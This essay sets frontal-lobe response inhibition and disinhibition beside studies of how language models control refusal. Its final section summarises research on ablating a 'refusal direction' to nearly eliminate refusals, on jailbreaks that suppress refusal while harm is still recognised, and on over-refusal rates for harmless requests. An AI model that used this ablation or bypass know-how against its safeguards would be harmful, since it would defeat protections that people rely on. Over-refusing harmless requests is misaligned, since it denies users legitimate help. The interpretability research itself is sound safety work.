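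To include missed signals, let m be the share of stop signals that never start the stop process, and F(t) the share of go responses that finish within t milliseconds. Then

failure rate = m + (1 − m) × F(D + S)

The table applies this formula to four imaginary people whose go times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 ms. The last column gives the stopping time a researcher would calculate from the trials with a 250 ms delay if they did not account for missed signals.

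| Person | Mean go time | True stopping time | Signals missed | Failures at 250 ms delay | Failures at 0 ms delay | Calculated stopping time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 450 ms | 200 ms | 0% | 50% | 0.6% | 200 ms |
| Slow to stop | 450 ms | 250 ms | 0% | 69% | 2% | 250 ms |
| Fast to go | 400 ms | 200 ms | 0% | 69% | 2% | 200 ms |
| Misses signals | 450 ms | 200 ms | 38% | 69% | 38% | 250 ms |

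The last three people fail equally often at the 250 ms delay. The calculated stopping time correctly accounts for the person who is fast to go, because that speed is visible on ordinary trials. But it makes the person who misses signals look slow to stop. To distinguish missed signals from slow stopping, researchers can present some stop signals at the same moment as the arrow, when almost any working stop process should win. Verbruggen and colleagues recommend either such trials or a statistical model that estimates m along with the stopping time.

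Even m covers two kinds of failure. A person may not notice the tone, which is a cue failure, or may notice it and still not begin to stop, which is a control failure. Researchers call both "trigger failures" because the button presses look the same.

Attention can also affect how long stopping takes. Haque and colleagues showed 12 people a moving bar that correctly predicted the side of the stop signal on about 70% of stop trials. When the signal appeared on the expected side, stopping took about 210 ms, and people failed to stop on 21% of trials at a delay of 100 ms. When it appeared on the other side, stopping took about 265 ms, and they failed on 44% of trials at the same delay. Stopping time includes the time taken to notice the signal, so a long stopping time does not necessarily mean that suppression is weak.

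People who expect a stop signal often wait for it. Waiting slows their go responses and reduces their failures to stop without making them any better at stopping, so researchers keep stop signals rare and tell participants not to wait.

Similar ambiguities arise with language models. If a model complies with more harmful requests after some disturbance, its control may have weakened, its tendency to answer may have grown, or it may no longer recognise the requests as harmful. The rate of harmful compliance alone cannot show which of these happened.

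### The proposed stopping circuit

*Hierarchical Organization of Bilateral Prefrontal‐Basal Ganglia Circuits for Response Inhibition Control* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the most influential account, in which the command to stop comes from two areas of the frontal lobes. One is the right inferior frontal cortex, on the lower outer side of the right lobe. The other is the pre-supplementary motor area, near the top of the lobe's inner surface, which helps to prepare movements.

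The command travels to the subthalamic nucleus, either directly or by a longer route that includes the caudate nucleus. The subthalamic nucleus excites the pallidum, another structure deep in the brain, which inhibits the thalamus. Since the thalamus normally helps drive the motor cortex, inhibiting it prevents the movement.

Several findings support parts of this chain. *Right inferior frontal gyrus damage is associated with impaired initiation* (Choo, Matzke and colleagues, 2022) cites electrical stimulation work that found a direct connection between the right inferior frontal cortex and the subthalamic nucleus. How fast healthy people stop is related to the condition of these fibres. Matzke and colleagues report that stop signals suppress even muscles that the task does not use, as expected if the circuit acts on the whole motor system.

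Neuroscientists broadly agree that in the last steps of stopping an action, the basal ganglia interrupt the thalamus's support for movement, but they disagree about what the right inferior frontal cortex contributes.

### Brake or cue detector?

In 2003 Aron and colleagues found that patients with damage to the right inferior frontal cortex had long stop-signal reaction times. A year later Aron, Robbins and Poldrack concluded that, within the prefrontal cortex, inhibition depends on this region alone. They defended a revised version of this theory in *Right inferior frontal cortex* (2014). They proposed that a stop signal, an unexpected event or a person's own rule can activate the region, which then acts as a brake, slowing, pausing or cancelling an action through its connections with the basal ganglia.

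Stopping is hard to study separately from noticing the signal to stop, because that signal is always an important cue as well. In *The role of the right inferior frontal gyrus*, Hampshire, Chamberlain and colleagues (2010) separated the two by keeping the display the same and changing only the instructions. Fourteen people in a brain scanner watched left and right arrows, about a quarter of which were followed by an up arrow. In the first block they silently counted the up arrows, in the second they pressed a button when one appeared, and in the third they had to withhold a response.

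The right inferior frontal cortex became more active at the up arrows in all three blocks. It was less active during counting than in the other two blocks, but its activity did not differ significantly between pressing and withholding. Withholding was much harder, with about 14 errors compared with fewer than one when pressing. Hampshire and colleagues conclude that the region detects cues that matter for the current task, and that stopping is only one case of this.

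The counting condition provides the strongest evidence because the up arrow did not require people to stop anything. The similar activity for pressing and withholding is weaker evidence, since 14 people may be too few to reveal a modest difference. Aron and colleagues also object to a later experiment with a similar pressing task, arguing that people in such tasks probably prepare a movement early and hold it back until the cue, which would itself engage a brake. Hampshire and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that people would be holding back on every trial, so the resulting activity would be part of the baseline, not the response to the up arrow.

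Swick and Chatham (2014), in *Ten years of inhibition revisited*, favour context monitoring, the theory that the region detects signs that a different action is needed. Chatham and colleagues had earlier used a task in which people had to complete their response and then repeat it when given the signal. Stopping would have been a mistake, yet the region was more active than in the stop-signal task. Swick and Chatham also object that the brake theory is hard to refute if its defenders can attribute any such activity to a brake that had no visible effect.

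They also dispute the emphasis on the right hemisphere. Swick and colleagues had given the go/no-go letter task to 12 patients with damage to the left inferior frontal cortex and the nearby insula. The patients made more false alarms than healthy people, and the gap was wider when Xs were rare and the habit of pressing was stronger. They missed fewer than 1% of the other letters, so they were not simply inattentive. Five patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, performed normally.

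Aron and colleagues reply that the left hemisphere patients may have had trouble keeping the rule about the letter X in verbal memory, especially under time pressure. This would explain why they also made more errors when half the letters were Xs and there was little habit to resist. Aron and colleagues add that the patients pressed faster when Xs were rare, which could have made the memory problem worse. Healthy people also sped up, though by less, and the patients were still no faster than the healthy people, so haste alone is unlikely to explain the errors.

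Aron and colleagues note that the signal slowed people's first response in the repeated-response task, as a brake would. They suggest that braking is an automatic part of noticing an important event, even when it does not help. People always did this task before the stop-signal task, so practice may explain the difference in activity between the two.

Their best evidence against pure monitoring comes from a study by Molenberghs and colleagues, in which people pressed a button for every digit except 3. Four of six patients with damage that included the right inferior frontal cortex wrongly pressed on at least 60% of the 3s. When the researchers retested two of them years later, they still made many such errors, but they had no difficulty when told to press only for the rare digit, so they could evidently detect it. The brake theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence comes from two patients,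 and pressing for a rare digit does not require interrupting a habit at the right moment.

Choo and colleagues repeated the original lesion study with a method that estimates trigger failures. They tested 16 patients with damage to the right inferior frontal cortex, 16 with damage elsewhere and 32 healthy people. The first group failed to trigger the stop process on an estimated 16% of stop trials, compared with 3% for their healthy counterparts and 2% for the other patients. By the standard method, the first group's stopping time was 307 ms, 76 ms longer than their healthy counterparts'. When the analysis allowed for trigger failures, the gap shrank to 35 ms (95% interval −2 to 73 ms), so more than half of the apparent slowness was an artefact of the kind shown in the table.

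Choo and colleagues also recorded brain waves from the scalp. In healthy people, a stop signal triggers short bursts of activity over the frontal cortex, followed by bursts over the areas that control movement. In the patients with right inferior frontal damage, the frontal bursts did not increase after a stop signal. But when a frontal burst did occur, the burst over the movement areas followed as usual. The researchers conclude that the damage impairs the ability to start inhibition but not to carry it out.

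The first half of this conclusion is better supported than the second. The analysis of the second burst used only trials on which the patients stopped successfully, which biased it towards finding that execution was intact. The patients also stopped on about half of the trials without the usual increase in frontal bursts, which suggests either that these bursts are not essential or that scalp electrodes miss some of them. Choo and colleagues leave open whether the region specifically triggers inhibition or detects any striking event, so the patients' errors could be control failures or cue failures.

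Masharipov, Korotkov and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence for non-selective response inhibition in uncertain contexts*, scanned 34 people during a go/no-go task in which the two kinds of trial were equally likely. Several areas that earlier studies had linked to inhibition, including the left inferior frontal cortex, showed practically the same activity whether people pressed or refrained. Masharipov and colleagues infer that when people are uncertain, the brain holds back every response until it has identified the stimulus. Studies that look for inhibition by subtracting go activity from no-go activity would then miss it. But areas that only identify the stimulus would also be equally active on both kinds of trial. The earlier studies do not rule this out, because their comparison blocks contained only "go" stimuli, so people did not need to tell the stimuli apart.

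Lin and colleagues asked 20 people to press a button when they saw real Chinese words and refrain when they saw invented ones. Refraining activated the inferior frontal cortex on both sides. In sessions with faster responses, the right side was more closely coupled with parts of the basal ganglia, but the left side did not seem to be involved. Lin and colleagues propose that the right hemisphere leads and the left assists. Since reading depends heavily on the left hemisphere, some of the activity there may have come from judging the words.

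The right inferior frontal cortex appears to help start the process of stopping an action, and deeper brain structures probably carry it out. It is still unclear whether this frontal region has any role specific to stopping.

### Competition without a brake

Both sides of this dispute accept that something suppresses the response. But a response may often fail to appear only because a different one was stronger. Munakata and colleagues distinguish two kinds of inhibition on this basis, and *Development of directed global inhibition, competitive inhibition and behavioural inhibition* gives an everyday example of each. A child who obeys the order "Don't touch!" has to stop, which requires directed global inhibition. Someone who is used to pushing office doors and meets one that must be pulled has to replace a habit with another action. This requires competitive inhibition, in which strengthening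 one response is enough to weaken its rivals.

For example, suppose the chance of each response equals its share of the total strength. If a habit has a strength of 6 and an instructed response has a strength of 2, the habit has a 75% chance of occurring. If attention to the instruction raises the second strength to 18, the habit's chance falls to 25%, although its own strength is still 6. Damage that returned the instructed response to 2 would bring the habit's chance back to 75%. An observer might conclude that the damage had released the habit from inhibition, although the habit was never inhibited.

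MacLeod, in *The Concept of Inhibition in Cognition*, warns against inferring inhibition from worse performance. The slowing in the Stroop task, for example, is interference, an observed effect that inhibition may or may not explain. Its size also depends on which neutral condition researchers use for comparison. Inhibition between neurons is not evidence of cognitive inhibition either, because it occurs whatever the mind is doing. *In Opposition to Inhibition* (MacLeod, Dodd and colleagues, 2003) had already taken a sceptical view. Werner, Inzlicht and Ford (2022), in *Whither Inhibition?*, go further and propose that psychologists treat inhibition as an outcome people want to achieve, not as the process that achieves it.

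MacLeod's doubts concern thoughts and memories, and he accepts that people can cancel actions. The stop-signal task is hard to explain as competition between responses, because the tone does not call for another movement. But "do nothing" could itself be treated as a competing response, so researchers need evidence that distinguishes inhibition from competition.

MacLeod considers the independent cue the most convincing test of inhibition in memory. In a simple version, people learn the pairs "fruit–orange" and "fruit–banana" and then practise only the second. They later find it harder to recall "orange" when given "fruit". Competition can explain this, because "fruit" now brings "banana" to mind. But if competition is the only cause, a new cue that suggests "orange" and not "banana" should work normally. If recall is still poor, the memory of "orange" itself seems to be suppressed. Anderson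 and Spellman found this result in 1995 with a more elaborate procedure. Some laboratories have replicated it and others have not.

When people stop an action, muscles that have no part in the task are also suppressed. This is evidence for a brake, since competition should weaken only the rival response. It is not conclusive, because surprising events also suppress movement when nobody has to stop, so the suppression might accompany successful stopping without causing it.

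Lesions could provide a stronger test. Damage to a brake should impair plain stopping more than switching to another action, while damage that weakens the alternative response should impair switching more. According to *Dynamic Neural Deactivation Bridges Direct and Competitive Inhibition Processes*, prefrontal damage can impair direct inhibition and largely spare competitive inhibition. Without patients who show the reverse, direct inhibition might just be harder and therefore more easily impaired.

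The question applies to language models too, because a model refuses by writing a refusal, which competes with the harmful answer from the first token on. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so training could make harmful answers rare just by making refusals more probable. Researchers could test this by preventing the model from choosing the opening words of a refusal. If training had only strengthened the refusal, the harmful answer would be as likely relative to the remaining options as it was before training. If it were less likely, training must also have weakened the harmful answer.

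## Disinhibited conduct after frontal damage and its different causes

Frontal lobe damage can change how a person behaves at work, at home and among strangers, sometimes permanently. Neurologists call much of this conduct disinhibited, which suggests that inhibitory control has failed. That seems true of some patients, but others behave badly for different reasons.

### Three clinical pictures

The effects of frontal damage depend on its location. *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (Loring and Meador, 2006) describes three syndromes. Patients with damage to the outer side of the lobes have trouble planning and switching between tasks. Patients with damage to the inner surface become apathetic, and some hardly speak or move. Damage to the underside, the orbitofrontal cortex, changes the personality and makes patients impulsive, irritable, outspoken and less worried. *Neuropsychology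 of prefrontal cortex* (Siddiqui, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2008) adds euphoria, a voracious appetite and sexual disinhibition to the orbitofrontal symptoms, and notes that thinking skills remain relatively intact.

Many researchers instead use the term ventromedial prefrontal cortex, for a region that overlaps with the orbitofrontal cortex. Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, define it as the lower half of the prefrontal cortex's inner surface plus the inner part of its underside, and warn that it has no agreed borders. In the 1970s Blumer and Benson described patients with damage in this area who were brash and made ruinous decisions, although standard tests found little or no loss of intelligence. These patients were also apathetic, which a loss of inhibition would not explain.

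Phineas Gage is the most famous case, but the evidence about him is thin. His doctor, John Harlow, published a first report in 1848 that mostly described Gage's physical recovery, though it mentioned that he was childish and would not take $1,000 for a few pebbles. Henry Bigelow of Harvard then examined him and declared him "quite recovered in faculties of body and mind". Loring and Meador report that American medical journals cited the case 14 times before 1868 without mentioning a change in behaviour. Harlow first described a man so profane and unreliable that his employers would not take him back in 1868, after Gage's death. This description may fit only part of Gage's later life, because he went on to drive stagecoaches in Chile for several years and may have regained much of his self-control.

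Behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia gradually destroys the frontal and temporal lobes. Its symptoms include apathy, loss of empathy, compulsive habits and disinhibition, according to *What Do We Mean by Behavioral Disinhibition in Frontotemporal Dementia?* (Magrath Guimet, Miller and colleagues, 2021). Disinhibited patients may make sexual comments, joke constantly or approach strangers. About three quarters of people with the disease are disinhibited, compared with 17 to 30% of people with Alzheimer's disease, according to figures cited in *Disinhibition in dementia related to reduced morphometric similarity of cognitive control network* (Jenkins, Heywood and colleagues, 2024). To recognise disinhibition, doctors have to ask what the patient was like before and what counts as rude in the patient's culture. For example, greeting a near stranger with a kiss is normal in much of Latin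 America.

The French neurologist François Lhermitte described the third picture, utilisation behaviour, in 1983. His patients took and used whatever he put within reach, such as a glass, whereas a healthy person would ask what to do with it. Iaccarino, Chieffi and Iavarone (2014), in *Utilization Behavior*, note that such patients see no conflict between their actions and their intentions, and say they wanted to do what they did.

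Patients may also have taken Lhermitte's gesture as an invitation. Shallice and colleagues therefore left objects on the desk, away from the patient, who was busy with another task, and called any use of the objects incidental utilisation. Results depend heavily on the method. Besnard and colleagues tested 60 patients, 30 of them with frontal lesions, and saw no incidental utilisation. Lhermitte's method produced the behaviour in 3 of the frontal patients, and a third method, in which objects suddenly appeared while patients were describing an everyday activity, produced it in 12. Findings in frontotemporal dementia vary just as much. One group observed utilisation behaviour in 78% of patients with the behavioural variant, and another never observed it.

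Lhermitte thought that the frontal lobes normally inhibit the parietal lobes, which respond to objects, and that damage releases this activity much as it releases the grasp reflex. Norman and Shallice's theory does not require this inhibition. In their account, the sight of an object activates a learned routine, which competes with other routines for control of behaviour. A supervisory system supports the routine that fits the person's goal. Without that support, the routine that the object triggers usually wins. This account is close to the competitive inhibition described earlier, and it may explain why some patients with utilisation behaviour perform normally on the Stroop task, where a general loss of inhibition should have impaired them.

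### Why one label covers several failures

In the classical model, the frontal lobes inhibit impulses from elsewhere in the brain. Magrath Guimet and colleagues point out that even this model allows two causes of bad behaviour, which they call "loss of brakes" and "excess gas". They add two more. A patient may fail to register signs of punishment, such as other people's disapproval, that would normally deter them. The paper links this failure to the salience network, a group of regions, including the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, that respond to whatever currently matters to the person. A patient may also have lost the knowledge of what is socially acceptable, which the paper links to the anterior temporal lobes.

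Three everyday examples illustrate these failures. One patient asks strangers about private matters and does not understand why this is wrong. Another walks into the women's toilets at work to see a colleague he likes. He agrees afterwards that this was inappropriate, but it does not trouble him, and he does it again. A third patient shoplifts, knows that it is wrong and feels guilty.

The Neuropsychiatric Inventory, a common questionnaire for carers, covers disinhibition with a single item, so all three patients could get the same score. The problem extends beyond dementia. Wood and Worthington (2017) argue in *Neurobehavioral Abnormalities Associated with Executive Dysfunction after Traumatic Brain Injury* that many disinhibited acts after a head injury come from misjudging the context rather than from impulsivity, as when a person swears at a family meal as they might at work.

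Two language disorders related to frontotemporal dementia suggest that disinhibition can come from temporal damage. In the semantic variant of primary progressive aphasia, also called semantic dementia, people lose the meanings of words and objects as their anterior temporal lobes shrink. Disinhibition is among their most frequent behavioural symptoms and appears early. In the non-fluent variant, which affects the frontal lobes more than the temporal lobes, disinhibition is often milder and consists mostly of impulsiveness. If lost frontal restraint were the only cause, we would expect people with the non-fluent variant to be more disinhibited.

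The contrast is suggestive, but semantic dementia also regularly damages the back of the orbitofrontal cortex. Zahn, Green and colleagues (2017) acknowledge this in *Frontotemporal lobar degeneration and social behaviour*, but reply that earlier research independently linked both temporal and ventromedial frontal damage to inappropriate behaviour. The frontal damage in non-fluent patients may also lie in areas that matter more for speech than for conduct.

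### Imaging evidence against a purely prefrontal syndrome

Santillo, Lundblad and colleagues (2016), in *Grey and White Matter Clinico-Anatomical Correlates of Disinhibition in Neurodegenerative Disease*, looked for the brain regions whose condition best predicts disinhibition. They scanned 25 healthy people and 21 patients, 12 with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia and 9 with progressive supranuclear palsy, which damages the brainstem and basal ganglia and often impairs frontal functions.

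The main measure was the Hayling test. In its first part, people complete sentences with a fitting word. In the second, they must suppress the obvious word and give one that makes no sense. For example, after "London is a very lively…", "banana" is correct and "city" is an error. The median error score was 4.5 for healthy people, 7 for patients with supranuclear palsy and 23 for those with frontotemporal dementia.

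Patients made more errors if their cortex was thinner in three areas of the right hemisphere: the orbitofrontal cortex, the insula and the parahippocampal gyrus, which is part of the temporal lobe. Errors also increased with damage to the right uncinate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres between the temporal lobe and the orbitofrontal cortex. The thickness of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex had no detectable relation to errors, even though frontotemporal dementia had thinned it. Carers' ratings of disinhibited behaviour were related to the condition of several fibre bundles, but not to the thickness of any cortical area.

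Santillo and colleagues conclude that inhibitory control depends on a network of frontal, insular and temporal regions. They also consider a simpler explanation, that the Hayling test requires other abilities that depend on those regions. Their data cannot rule this out, since a patient has to understand a sentence to avoid completing it. With only 21 patients, the study could also have missed a modest effect of the ventromedial cortex. The orbitofrontal cortex is itself prefrontal, so the results extend the classical picture more than they refute it.

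Jenkins and colleagues had a much larger sample, 75 patients with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia and 111 with a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's dementia. Carers reported disinhibition in 62 of the first group and 27 of the second. The researchers divided each patient's cortex into 360 regions and measured seven features of each, such as thickness, volume and curvature. They treated two regions as connected if their profiles were similar, a property called morphometric similarity. They then calculated how efficiently each network was connected:

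global efficiency = average of 1/d over all pairs of regions

Here d is the length of the shortest path between two regions, so efficiency is high when most pairs are only a few steps apart.

In both diseases, the disinhibited patients had lower efficiency in the cognitive control network, which includes frontal and parietal areas (p = 0.016). The effect was small, explaining about 3% of the variation not explained by the other factors. It would not be significant after a standard correction for the four similar analyses the researchers ran, which requires p below 0.0125. In the salience network, disinhibited patients had lower efficiency than other patients if they had frontotemporal dementia, but higher efficiency if they had Alzheimer's.

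Jenkins and colleagues see their result as further evidence against a purely prefrontal syndrome, but it is weak evidence because the network contains many prefrontal regions and similarity is only a proxy for physical connections. Strokes provide more direct evidence. According to Hoffmann (2013), in *The Human Frontal Lobes and Frontal Network Systems*, doctors have reported frontal syndromes after isolated lesions of the brainstem, the cerebellum and the temporal and parietal lobes. So a doctor cannot tell which function has failed from disinhibited conduct alone or from the site of a lesion alone.

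### EVR and the gap between knowing and doing

Eslinger and Damasio's patient EVR is the best-known example of someone who seemed to know how to behave but did not act accordingly. He was a successful accountant of 35 when surgeons removed a large tumour pressing on his frontal lobes. The operation left damage to the orbitofrontal cortex and the lower inner surface of the frontal lobes on both sides. EVR then left his job for a business venture with a former colleague who had been fired, and lost all his savings. He lost other jobs because he was late and disorganised. His long marriage ended, and a second ended soon afterwards. Yet he scored normally or better on nearly all standard tests of intelligence, language and attention.

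In 1991 Saver and Damasio tested whether EVR had lost his social knowledge. Zahn and colleagues report that he performed normally when asked about the consequences of social behaviour. So he did not seem to behave as he did because he didn't know what his actions would lead to.

But EVR is a poor example of lost inhibition. Loring and Meador note that his manners and temper remained appropriate, and *Executive function in high-functioning autism* mentions that he could take two hours or more to choose a restaurant, longer than an impulsive man would take. By contrast, Blair and Cipolotti (2000), in *Impaired social response reversal. A case of 'acquired sociopathy'*, describe a patient, J.S., who became highly aggressive and callous after an injury to the right frontal region, including the orbitofrontal cortex. Researchers have used the term "acquired sociopathy" for both men.

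Damasio explains such cases with the somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that the ventromedial cortex links a situation to the emotions a person felt in similar situations, and that these emotions steer the person's choices. Someone with damage to this link would still know the facts, but the facts would influence their choices less than usual. To test this, Bechara and colleagues designed the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people draw cards from four decks. Two decks offer large wins but lose money in the long run, and the other two make money. Healthy people gradually come to avoid the losing decks, and their palms begin to sweat slightly before they draw from one. Patients with ventromedial damage keep choosing the losing decks and show no such warning response.

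Other explanations also fit these results. The losing decks seem to pay well at first, so players have to stop choosing something that seemed rewarding. Schneider and Koenigs cite several experiments in which patients with ventromedial damage were slow to change their choices after the rewarded option changed. They also report that damage to the outer side of the frontal lobes can impair performance on the gambling task, probably by weakening planning and memory. In a study of 344 patients, however, poor performance on the task was most strongly associated with ventromedial damage.

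Zahn and colleagues offer the most direct reply to the idea that such patients know how to behave but cannot act on that knowledge. They tested 19 patients with features of behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia, semantic dementia or both, and 19 healthy people. In one task, participants saw a social act and two possible consequences, and pointed to the more closely related one. For example, ignoring an employer's requests is more likely to lead to a lower standard of living than to a violent attack. In another, they chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a word for social behaviour. A third task used abstract figures to check that patients could cope with the format.

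Nearly all the patients could match the figures, but 16 of the 19 were impaired on social concepts, 10 on short-term consequences and 9 on long-term consequences. Six patients were disproportionately impaired on social concepts compared with long-term consequences, and one showed the reverse. Among the 15 with suitable scans, those who had lost relatively more tissue at the front tip of the frontal lobes than in the right anterior temporal lobe did relatively worse on long-term consequences. Zahn and colleagues conclude that such patients often no longer know what appropriate behaviour is, and so "can therefore not be expected to behave accordingly".

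Zahn and colleagues suggest that EVR may have passed because his test relied on short-term consequences or familiar rules. This is plausible, but they have not given their test to patients like him. They also did not measure how well their patients could suppress a response, so the patients may have lost both knowledge and restraint. About half had normal scores for long-term consequences, so their conduct needs another explanation. In an earlier interview study that Zahn and colleagues discuss, all 16 patients with the behavioural variant could describe the possible consequences of their actions, but 12 were not very concerned about them.

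Group studies of people with ventromedial lesions also suggest that EVR may have been unusual. Schneider and Koenigs cite an experiment by Peters and colleagues in which such patients thought of fewer workable solutions to everyday problems, such as an angry friend at a party. EVR's case shows that someone can do badly in everyday life and still pass a test of social knowledge, but not how common this is.

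Single cases are also hard to interpret because similar damage can have very different effects. *A Lesion-Proof Brain?* describes a woman, CG, whose two strokes damaged much of her right hemisphere, including frontal areas, and parts of the insula and amygdala on both sides. She still performed normally on tests of executive function, emotion and social understanding. Another patient, K.M., injured both frontal lobes at 16 and became epileptic, violent and destructive. When he was 27, surgeons removed about a third of his frontal lobes. Afterwards he was pleasant and considerate, and he later served in the army. Loring and Meador attribute his earlier behaviour to harmful activity in the damaged tissue. Removing it may have ended an abnormal drive or allowed the remaining tissue to exert control again.

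### Four causes and how to tell them apart

The stopping experiments distinguished cue failure, control failure and raised drive. The dementia cases add a fourth cause, knowledge loss, in which the patient's knowledge of what is harmful or improper has degraded. Each of these four causes needs a different test.

A person with cue failure may be able to explain the rule in conversation and still miss the sign. The man in the women's toilets may be an example, since he knew the rule but did not register other people's disapproval. A test has to present the signs themselves, such as faces, gestures or tones of voice, rather than describe them. In *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005), 20 patients with ventromedial damage were worse than 23 healthy people at interpreting nonverbal expressions of emotion, while nine patients with damage to the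 outer side of the lobes were not. If cue failure is the only problem, pointing out the sign should be enough. The man repeated his mistake after someone had done so, which suggests that his control was also impaired.

The shoplifter seems to be a case of control failure, since he knew that he was doing wrong, although his guilt may have come only afterwards. *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* describes a clearer case, a man who had a severe head injury at the age of nine and attacked friends for trivial reasons. He avoided apologising to them because he foresaw that he might be unable to stop himself from attacking again if they reproached him. The stop-signal task can identify control failure if researchers also check for missed signals and fast ordinary responses. The Hayling test does something similar for words, and its first part shows whether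 the patient can complete sentences normally.

Raised drive may explain the behaviour of PG, a patient with severe frontal and temporal damage from encephalitis. Brazzelli, Colombo and colleagues report in *Spared and impaired cognitive abilities after bilateral frontal damage* that she started activities on her own only to satisfy an "enhanced urge to eat and play games". Overeating alone would not prove a raised drive, because someone with a normal appetite may also overeat if they cannot stop. Researchers therefore need to measure the urge to eat when nothing forbids eating.

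McBride, Sumner and colleagues (2013), in *Exaggerated object affordance and absent automatic inhibition in alien hand syndrome*, tested a woman whose right hand made purposeful movements against her will. She responded faster with that hand when a picture showed an object suited to it, which suggests that objects had an unusually strong pull on the hand. In a separate experiment, the hand lacked a form of automatic inhibition. She therefore seems to have had both raised drive and control failure, unless the missing inhibition also caused the strong pull.

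The patient who questions strangers about private matters and cannot see what is wrong with it shows knowledge loss. Zahn and colleagues' tasks can identify this loss because they require only a judgement and create no urge that the patient must resist. The matching task with abstract figures helps to rule out poor eyesight or confusion about the instructions. Such a patient should still be able to stop when told to.

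The table gives the results one would expect from a patient with only one of the four problems.

| Cause | Can explain the rule | Recognises the sign when it occurs | Strength of the tendency when nothing forbids it | Can stop when told to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue failure | Yes | No | Normal | Yes |
| Control failure | Yes | Yes | Normal | No |
| Raised drive | Yes | Yes | Unusually high | Yes, except for the strengthened tendency |
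| Knowledge loss | No | Only if its meaning is still known | Normal | Yes |

Few patients will match a single row. Strokes and injuries often damage several regions at once. Dementia spreads, so a patient who begins with one of these problems may later develop others.

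## How refusal is controlled inside a language model

Neurologists have to infer what a patient has lost from the patient's behaviour, but researchers with a model's parameters can look directly for a gate that controls refusal by reading any activation, changing it and running the same request again.

### What a gate would have to show

If a gate controls refusal, three things should be true. First, the model should recognise a harmful request as harmful whether or not it refuses, because otherwise a failure to refuse could be a cue failure or knowledge loss. Second, changing some component should alter how often the model refuses but not its abilities. Third, the model should refuse less often as researchers weaken that component's signal and more often as they strengthen it. Crude damage can also stop a model from refusing, but it is unlikely to produce an orderly change in both directions.

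Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Transformer*, built a gate into a small Llama model by inserting a "safety bit", a single value of 0 or 1, halfway through it. They first trained the new parts to set the bit by classifying requests as safe or unsafe. Then they trained the model on each request twice, once with a helpful answer and the bit at 1, and once with a refusal and the bit at 0. Only the bit distinguished the two cases, so the model had to learn to follow it. The table shows the results on 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests.

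| Setting | Safe requests answered | Unsafe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Bit fixed at 1 | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Bit fixed at 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Model sets the bit itself | 32.8% | 99.5% |

The control works well, and most errors come from the model misjudging whether a request is safe. When the model set the bit itself, it refused about two thirds of the safe requests. With the bit fixed at 1, it still refused 39% of the unsafe requests, presumably because the Llama model kept some of its earlier refusal training. Ordinary chat models were not designed with a gate, so researchers have to search for one.

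### The refusal direction

The best-known candidate for what controls refusal is the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. It is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Researchers take both averages at the same point near the end of the prompt. They compute one direction for each layer and keep the one that works best on a separate set of requests.

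*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) confirmed the basic result in a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. Unmodified, the model refused 71.3% of harmful requests and 0.8% of harmless ones. Removing the direction reduced its refusal rate on harmful requests to 0.2%, and adding a direction of the same kind made it refuse 99.8% of harmless ones.

These figures depend on what counts as a refusal. The study looked for stock phrases in the first 12 tokens of a reply, so a model that declined with different wording would count as no longer refusing. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found that a similar phrase list recognised only 36% of the refusals among 50 replies they had labelled by hand. Those replies came from a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and phrase lists may do better on ordinary chat models.

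Removing the direction seems to leave a model's abilities largely intact. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, removed it from three chat models and found no significant change on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They also tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. Scores on one of the three tests fell by about four points (p = 0.063), so a small loss is possible.

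### Recognising harm and refusing

A difference between averages captures everything that distinguishes the two groups of requests. Harmful requests differ from harmless ones in harmfulness, topic and wording, and the model tends to refuse them. The "refusal direction" could therefore mix recognition of harm with control of refusal, and removing it could cause a cue failure, a control failure or both.

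Refusal depends partly on grammar. In *Mood Matters* (2026), harmful requests were refused every time when phrased as commands and 98% of the time when phrased as statements. These two forms also produced the most over-refusal, with 25% of harmless commands and 30% of harmless statements refused. But harmful meaning could still lead to refusal when the researchers suppressed the signal for grammatical form.

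*Minionese* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Zhao and colleagues separated recognition of harm from refusal. They found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the request and another for refusal at the tokens that follow it, and showed that the two had different effects. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal training) suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful, which in a patient would be a failure of control.

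Sun and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with NeuroCogMap, which groups a model's internal features into 270 "parcels", much as neuroscientists divide up the cortex. They compared a small Gemma model's successful refusals with its failures to refuse. During refusals, parcels associated with legal and moral evaluation and with negation were more active. During failures, activity shifted to parcels for concrete actions and step-by-step guidance, and a parcel for illicit behaviour was also more active. They conclude that the model still represented the harm but that its control over behaviour had failed.

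Some of this contrast may only reflect the text the model was writing, since a refusal contains negation and moral language and a harmful answer contains instructions. The connections between parcels, at least, came from activity during the answer, after the model had already decided whether to refuse. Sun and colleagues found better evidence of a cause by adjusting the parcels, which raised the model's refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 38.3% to 98.6%.

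### One direction or many

*Minionese* also describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found cone-shaped families of directions in which every direction could control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared eleven categories of reasons for refusing, including hate speech, help with crimes, requests that lack necessary information and requests that treat the model as a person.

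Each category gave its own direction. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for a right angle. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes were close, at 0.92. Those for help with crimes and incomplete requests were much further apart, at 0.40, and those for over-refusal and incomplete requests were almost at a right angle (−0.06).

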